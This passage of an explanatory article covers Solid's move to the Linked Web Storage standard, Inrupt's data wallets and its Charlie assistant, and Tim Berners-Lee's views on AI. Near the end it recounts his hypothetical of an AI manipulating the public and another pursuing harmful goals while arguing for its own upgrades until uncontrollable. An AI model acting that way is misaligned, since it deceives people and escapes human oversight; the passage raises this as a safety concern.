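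In October 2024, just after the Web Foundation closed, the Open Data Institute (ODI) took over the Solid project, its protocol and community. According to Inrupt, W3C members had also voted to form a working group to standardise Solid. The group, called Linked Web Storage, started that month, according to *Solid*, a 2025 slide presentation by the ODI's project lead.

The W3C working group published its first draft, *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0*, on 31 March 2026. Berners-Lee is one of the draft's former editors. The group has also drafted four ways for users to prove their identity, according to CADE Project's *W3C publishes draft authentication standards for Linked Web Storage*.

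W3C published the latest draft of the main protocol on 23 November 2026. It keeps Solid's basic arrangement, in which different applications work on the same stored data and a server enforces the permissions. Some details differ enough to break existing software. For example, an item's URL in Solid shows which container it is in, while in Linked Web Storage the URL can be unrelated to the container and the server provides that information separately. The draft is not yet a Candidate Recommendation.

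Developers needed something stable in the meantime, so the ODI, with support from Google.org, coordinated Solid26, a bundle of fixed specifications and guidance and the first of a planned annual series. The announcement for programmers, *Solid26 for Developers*, calls the bundle "a stable foundation, not a finished product". An overview, *Solid26*, set the launch for the end of April 2026, alongside a hackathon and conference. According to the overview, Linked Web Storage is expected to standardise only part of Solid, with later Solid releases building on the result.

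The choice of access rules caused an argument. The protocol lets a server use either WAC or ACP but requires applications to support both, and most support only one. Early drafts of Solid26 recommended ACP. The community group then surveyed existing software in March 2026:

| | WAC | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Server implementations | 13 | 4 |
| Services running it | 11 | 1 |
| Client implementations | 19 | 4 |

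The group chose WAC based on these figures. Christoph Braun, the group's co-chair, records in *On Solid26* (2026) that Berners-Lee argued in April for recommending ACP equally. Braun found no agreement for that and asked members not to obstruct the decision. The draft guide mentions ACP only as a more complex alternative. Berners-Lee was arguing for a rival to the scheme he had proposed in 2009, and he no longer had a Director's power to settle the matter.

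### Gaps in the software

Braun and Jesse Wright, who leads the ODI's work on Solid, edit the draft guide and openly acknowledge its gaps. The most serious involves the profile behind a WebID. The protocol's companion documents require servers to protect the line that names the person's login service, but most servers don't. Anyone who can edit the profile can therefore replace that line with their own login service and impersonate the owner. A user who lets an app update their profile photo may also be enabling it to take over their identity.

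The guide also reports that no open-source Solid server supports the login procedure that the official specification recommends. Existing software uses a simpler one, which a separate document will describe. Some servers do not accept PATCH requests, although the protocol requires them to.

Other developers run into smaller incompatibilities. In *A consumer personal-AI built on Solid*, a post on the project's forum, one developer describes testing an app against someone else's pod server for the first time. The app sent data in one RDF format and crashed when the server returned it in another. The developer soon fixed the fault, but a common standard should prevent faults of this kind.

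Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute want to use pods for personal AI. In *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI* (2026), Spadea, Carta and colleagues write that Solid's standard login can require a lot of computation and be unintuitive for AI agents, and they propose giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. They also observe that current systems mostly treat pods as passive storage. They ran their experiments before fully integrating their system with Solid, so the results don't show how well pods would work in a more active role.

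### Objections and the July 2026 answers

One person at the webinar had opened a free pod in 2018 and lost access in 2020, when the host shut down without warning. The panel replied that all free pods in 2018 were experiments for developers and that hosts should have made this clear. They added that most hosted pods are still experimental, including those on solidcommunity.net, which the ODI now runs. The ODI hopes members of the EDM Association will become hosts and guarantee that customers can keep their data and move it.

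This answer is honest, but it leaves ordinary users with few safe places to store anything important. A failed host can also do more damage than a failed app, because a person whose WebID is on the same server as their pod loses their login along with their data.

Someone else asked how people could trust a pod host. The host's server enforces the access rules, so the pod's owner depends on it to apply them properly. The panel expected hosts to earn trust through experience and open inspection, or to already have it, as banks and governments might. Technically skilled people can run their own server. The EDM Association's Solid group also plans to certify hosts and applications.

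The panel suggested that a host could admit only apps on an approved list for sensitive data. This would protect people from malicious apps, but it would also let the host decide which apps its customers can use, giving the host some of the power that Solid is supposed to take away from large services.

Companies profit from holding data, and one questioner doubted that they would gain enough from Solid to give it up. The panel answered that companies can keep their data and still issue pods to customers, which would give them a fuller view of those customers, safer personal AI services and a way to share data with partners by consent. These are plausible reasons to adopt Solid, but a company that also keeps its own database has not solved the problem Berners-Lee started from. The panel allowed for records held outside pods, since a driving licence in a pod would be a trusted copy of a record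 held elsewhere, while a to-do list would be the original.

One questioner asked about adoption, saying Solid had struggled with it for ten years. The panel pointed to the W3C working group and to generative AI, which makes it quicker to write software for Solid and gives people a new reason to gather their data in one place. The ODI has already connected Solid to LibreChat, a chat program, so that users can keep and move their conversations with AI models, according to the ODI's *Solid World February 2026* (2026).

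Neither development shows that people are using pods. The March survey counted software and services, not users. The ODI lists deployments such as health record pilots in Greater Manchester, supply chain management in American construction and document sharing for people at risk of homelessness in Oregon. Many of its examples run on Inrupt's technology, so they are weaker evidence of whether a market of independent hosts is forming. The ODI's *Solid open call* of 2 September 2026 invited non-commercial groups to apply for six months of engineering help, with room for six projects.

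## Inrupt, AI assistants and his views on AI, 2017–2026

### A company beside the standard

Berners-Lee thought Solid needed a company as well as a standard, because some customers would want commercial products and services. In his history of Solid for W3C, he compares such a company's role to Netscape's in the early web. Netscape, which Marc Andreessen co-founded in 1994, sold browsers and server software. A business could buy from Netscape and still reach everyone else's sites, because the web's basic standards were open.

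In *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web* (2025), an interview with The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, Berners-Lee recalled that Mosaic's makers had wanted people to say they found things on Mosaic, not on the web. He said he had never opposed making money from the web. But any company that sells an open technology, including Inrupt, has a reason to make customers depend on its own version.

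In 2017, after the extra research that Mastercard funded, Berners-Lee and John Bruce formed Inrupt with backing from the venture capital firm Glasswing and other investors. Berners-Lee's history gives no amounts, and a headline listed in Inrupt's *Press & events* mentions only that he raised "millions". The company launched publicly in 2018. Its name combines "innovation" and "disruption", and the web address was available.

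John Bruce is Inrupt's chief executive and Berners-Lee is its chief technology officer. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, joined in 2019 and became chief of security architecture. In a 2025 blog post, *Privacy for Agentic AI*, Schneier explains that he hoped Solid could do for personal data what HTML had done for published information.

### What became of the early customers

Inrupt's main product is the Enterprise Solid Server, software that lets a large organisation run pods for its customers or citizens. It follows the open Solid standard, but its code is closed. Inrupt also paid for open-source work on Solid at Ghent University.

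The server came out in November 2020, when a Fortune headline announced that Solid had entered "the real world". Inrupt named the BBC, the NHS, NatWest and the government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, as early users. Their projects have had different fates:

- **BBC:** Berners-Lee told The Verge about a "watch party" project, in which people who logged on to the BBC got a data wallet to use alongside it. Real people tried it, but he called it a demo and mentioned no continuing service.
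- **NHS:** Greater Manchester announced a trial meant to give children a better start in life. The Open Data Institute still describes the health record work there as a pilot.
- **NatWest:** Berners-Lee did not mention the bank when he described Inrupt's work to The Verge in 2025.
- **Flanders:** He said the government already dealt with citizens through Solid-compatible data wallets. Four months later, Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it* (2026) described Flanders as one of several governments still testing such storage.

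Flanders is therefore the strongest candidate for a lasting service, though the two accounts differ on how far the work there has progressed. They could both be right if some services are running and others are still being tested.

Inrupt later worked with Visa, the payments company. Schneier wrote in May 2025 that the two companies had worked together for over two years, had completed a proof of concept and were setting up a test environment inside Visa for merchants, banks and AI companies. In January, Inrupt (2026) claimed that leading organisations in finance, retail, telecommunications and government were already adopting its approach, but it named only Visa.

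### From data wallets to agents

Inrupt now sells its technology as "data wallets", which hold a person's data and share it with consent. In a Financial Times article quoted in Inrupt's *The Web’s Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone* (2025), Berners-Lee said a wallet could store "everything from your driving license to photos to medical data". An "agentic wallet" is a data wallet that an AI agent can draw on. Schneier says the company used to call it an "active wallet".

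The new name came with a new argument for buying the product. People who tell one AI system a lot about themselves get better answers from it, but lose that benefit if they switch to a competitor. Inrupt's *Unlocking AI’s Full Potential with Customer Centricity* (2025) presents wallets as a solution, because people could take their data with them. Inrupt has also called ChatGPT's memory both the key to useful AI and an "existential threat", because OpenAI controls what the system stores.

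Companies risk losing contact with their customers. In *Charlie*, Bruce (2026) points to a personal finance service that OpenAI launched in May 2026 with Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other software. He argues that if customers manage their money inside ChatGPT, the bank becomes little more than a ledger. In support, Bruce cites Bob Hedges, a former Visa executive, and discloses that Hedges now advises Inrupt.

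A member of the Solid project's forum wrote in the thread *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid* that they did not think Inrupt's wallets were "actually Solid", though they allowed that others might disagree. Whether the wallets follow the standard matters for the argument about lock-in, because a wallet that works only with Inrupt's software would be another data silo.

### Charlie, from an idea to a demonstration

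Charlie began as a short piece of fiction. In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagined a man named Bob who was tired of assistants such as Alexa and Siri because they worked for other people. While Bob is on his exercise bike, his own assistant, Charlie, tells him that the latest offers for his art don't make sense after fees. It has devised a recipe for his vegan relatives and bought a small stake in a start-up, mainly to give him something in common with his mother-in-law. When Bob asks who Charlie works for, it answers, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob."

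In the story, Bob trusts Charlie because it works for him, so he gives it his financial, health and social data. The data makes Charlie more useful, which makes Bob trust it more.

In 2017 there was not yet an AI that could hold such a conversation. By February 2023, Berners-Lee was describing Charlie as an assistant like ChatGPT that would draw on people's pods, according to Fortune (2023). Inrupt had early demonstrations running by May 2025, and Berners-Lee and Bruce promised to show Charlie on stage in London on 3 June 2026, according to SXSW London's *Meet Charlie* (2026).

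The 2026 version sits between the user and an outside AI model. Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026) and Bruce's article describe how it handles a question:

1. The user asks something, and Charlie works out which data in the wallet is relevant.
2. It removes information that directly identifies the user.
3. It changes other personal details to similar but false ones.
4. It asks the user to approve what it is about to send.
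5. It passes the question and the altered data to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which writes the answer.
6. The wallet keeps a record of the exchange, so the user can later switch to a different model without starting again.

Berners-Lee gives the example of buying running shoes. An ordinary chatbot has only the information the runner gives it, while Charlie can also take into account that the runner is training for a half marathon, how far they run each week and whether they use roads or trails.

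The public could not use any of this in mid-2026. Inrupt had written in January that Charlie was "here now", but its June post ends with "Charlie is coming". The product page, *Meet Charlie*, invites people to join a newsletter for a chance to test it early. Inrupt plans to release Charlie through banks, phone companies, retailers and governments, and in July it was still looking for partners. The January claim may refer to Charlie's underlying wallet software, which organisations can already buy.

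### A question that blurring gets wrong

Changing details does little harm in the running-shoe case, because someone who runs 23 miles a week needs much the same shoes as someone who runs 20.

Suppose a woman with $9,900 in savings asks whether she can claim a benefit that is open only to people with less than $10,000. If Charlie changes her figure to $10,200, the model's answer will be that she should not apply, and she will lose money she is entitled to. Scaling all her figures by the same factor would not help, because the limit is a fixed public number.

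Charlie could instead ask the model for the rule and apply it to her real savings itself. That would give the right answer and keep the figure private, but Charlie would have to recognise when to do this, and the steps Inrupt describes do not include it. If it did not, she would have to let Charlie send the true amount. The same difficulty arises with questions about medicine doses, tax thresholds and legal deadlines, where people most need an assistant that knows their circumstances.

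After interviewing the founders on stage, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked whether slightly wrong data can produce an equally good answer with more privacy. His question appears in Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026). He was enthusiastic about the idea, but Inrupt's descriptions of Charlie include no test results that would answer his question.

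It is also uncertain how well Charlie protects privacy. If it altered the woman's savings differently each time, an AI company that could link her requests might average the numbers to estimate the real amount. If it always used the same false figures, the company could use them as a profile to recognise her. Bruce says AI models get "no personal data" from Charlie. Berners-Lee is more careful. In *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026), an AFP interview published by New Vision, he says the model still "gets a picture" of the user but can't really identify them from it.

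### Who does Charlie work for?

In June 2026, Bruce asked the question that Bob had asked in 2017 but answered it differently: "Both the bank and the consumer." The customer would get personal advice, and the bank would have a new way to reach its customers and could ask them for access to up-to-date data.

A customer's interests will often coincide with those of the company providing Charlie, for example when Charlie uses the customer's spending history to help with a budget. But a customer might ask whether to move their savings to a rival bank that pays more interest. Bob's Charlie would recommend the better rate, while a Charlie supplied by the customer's present bank would have to go against the bank's interests to give the same advice.

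Berners-Lee sets a stricter standard than Bruce. He told The Verge that an assistant should behave like a doctor or lawyer, who must serve the client's interests even when somebody else is paying. Inrupt could meet it by preventing banks from influencing Charlie's advice, but Bruce mentions no such rule in his article.

Thompson also asked why people who distrust AI companies should trust Inrupt. Bruce answered that they would not need to, because Inrupt cannot see the data and the wallet would come from an institution they already trust. "You trust your bank," he said. "You have to — they've got your money." That is a reasonable argument for letting a bank hold financial records, but it is less convincing for the medical and family information that made the original Charlie so useful.

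### The memoir and his hopes for AI

Berners-Lee published his memoir, *This Is for Everyone*, in September 2025. The title is a phrase he typed on a computer during the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics, where it appeared in lights around the stands. The book combines the history of the web with an argument about how to repair it, and parts of it are angry. He calls the trade in domain names "a revolting for-profit bonanza". Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, gave it three stars out of five. Eden enjoyed its bluntness about the web's villains but thought it fell between a life story and an account of a mission.

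Much of Berners-Lee's argument about AI follows from his complaint about social media. He argues that companies chose to build addictive feeds and could have chosen otherwise. In *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn’t be afraid of AI*, an essay for his publisher, he contrasts today's "attention economy", based on competition for people's time, with an "intention economy", in which technology helps them do what they set out to do. He expects personal agents to matter more than the large models that get the headlines.

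He also thinks AI may revive the Semantic Web. Most websites never published the data it needed, but AI systems can now extract that data from ordinary text. Berners-Lee suggested to The Verge that these systems might then exchange it as linked data, which would be more efficient than each system extracting it again.

Berners-Lee is fairly optimistic about jobs. He expects AI to take over routine work and displace some workers, who will need support, but he does not foresee permanent mass unemployment. He also thinks machine consciousness is possible and, eventually, probable.

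### Losing the links, and losing control

He is more worried about the web's business model. Many sites depend on advertising, which needs visitors, and people have less reason to visit if an AI system reads the pages and gives them the answer. "That whole model crumbles," he said in the interview, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Tim Berners-Lee warns AI may collapse the ad-funded web*. He thinks news and other factual sites are in more danger than music or poetry sites, according to Digiday's *Overheard at IAB Tech Lab Summit*.

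One possible remedy is to charge readers or AI companies a very small sum for each page. Berners-Lee said that W3C and MIT had worked on such micropayments at various times over several decades. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many websites, has begun blocking the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies unless those companies pay. This gives publishers some bargaining power, but Berners-Lee dislikes having one central company in that position.

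Dash (2026) argues in *Endgame for the Open Web* that the open web as people have known it may be nearing its end. Berners-Lee, by contrast, remains positive about most of the web and thinks its worst parts come from design choices that people can reverse.

Berners-Lee takes seriously the possibility that AI could threaten humanity, citing the concerns of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His essay imagines an AI that runs a company's public relations and learns to manipulate the public. Another AI, running the whole company, might choose goals that harm people and argue for upgrades to itself until nobody could control it. He concludes that people must contain such systems and proposes an international laboratory modelled on CERN where researchers would work together on safety.

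When Patel asked whether the leading AI companies would accept such restraint, Berners-Lee said he did not see it happening. He told AFP that AI would benefit from regulation, but he has also said it is hard to know what to regulate because the field changes so fast.

### Does AI need a W3C?

Berners-Lee often points out that AI has no equivalent of W3C, and says AI developers miss the benefits of working together. He persuaded browser companies to cooperate in the 1990s by arguing that a single web would grow enormously while several incompatible ones would each fail, so every company would do better with a share of the single web.

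That argument is harder to make to AI companies. A browser that could not open most web pages would have been nearly useless, but a chatbot is useful even if it is incompatible with every other chatbot. Its maker may gain from incompatibility, because customers find it harder to leave. A standards body would also not necessarily make AI safe, since systems can follow the same technical rules and still be dangerous.

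Standards could help with narrower problems, such as moving an assistant's memory from one company to another. A W3C community group adopted a charter for this in June 2026 (W3C, *Version 1.0 Charter Adopted*, 2026). The group plans a common format for what AI agents remember and ways to share and erase those memories. The format will not be a W3C standard because it comes from a community group, but it addresses the lock-in that Inrupt complains about.

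### Will people choose control?

Patel challenged the underlying idea that people will take control of their data if given the means. He said that people claim in surveys to care about privacy but still use Instagram. Many also prefer to have a company look after their passwords, because they forget them and want somebody who can restore access.

Berners-Lee replied that users' behaviour is hard to predict, and that people would still trust a company to look after their data wallets, though the company would use open standards so that its service worked with others. This answers the point about convenience well, because a wallet run by a bank could be as easy to use as Apple's iCloud, but it doesn't explain why people would switch.

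Companies also need a reason to take part. Patel cited DoorDash, a food delivery service that could lose its direct relationship with customers if AI agents placed their orders. Berners-Lee suggested that agents might favour delivery companies that copied each order into the customer's wallet, because the extra data would improve the agents' recommendations. That incentive would be weak until many customers had both a wallet and an agent.

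Charlie might ease this problem. In its answers for the EDM Association, the panel argued that a chatbot is useful from the start and adds to the wallet with every conversation, so it does not have to wait for other companies to supply data. But ChatGPT already has users, and its memory grows in the same way. When asked whether market forces alone could make services work together, Berners-Lee said he could not see it happening and mentioned proposals to require it by law.
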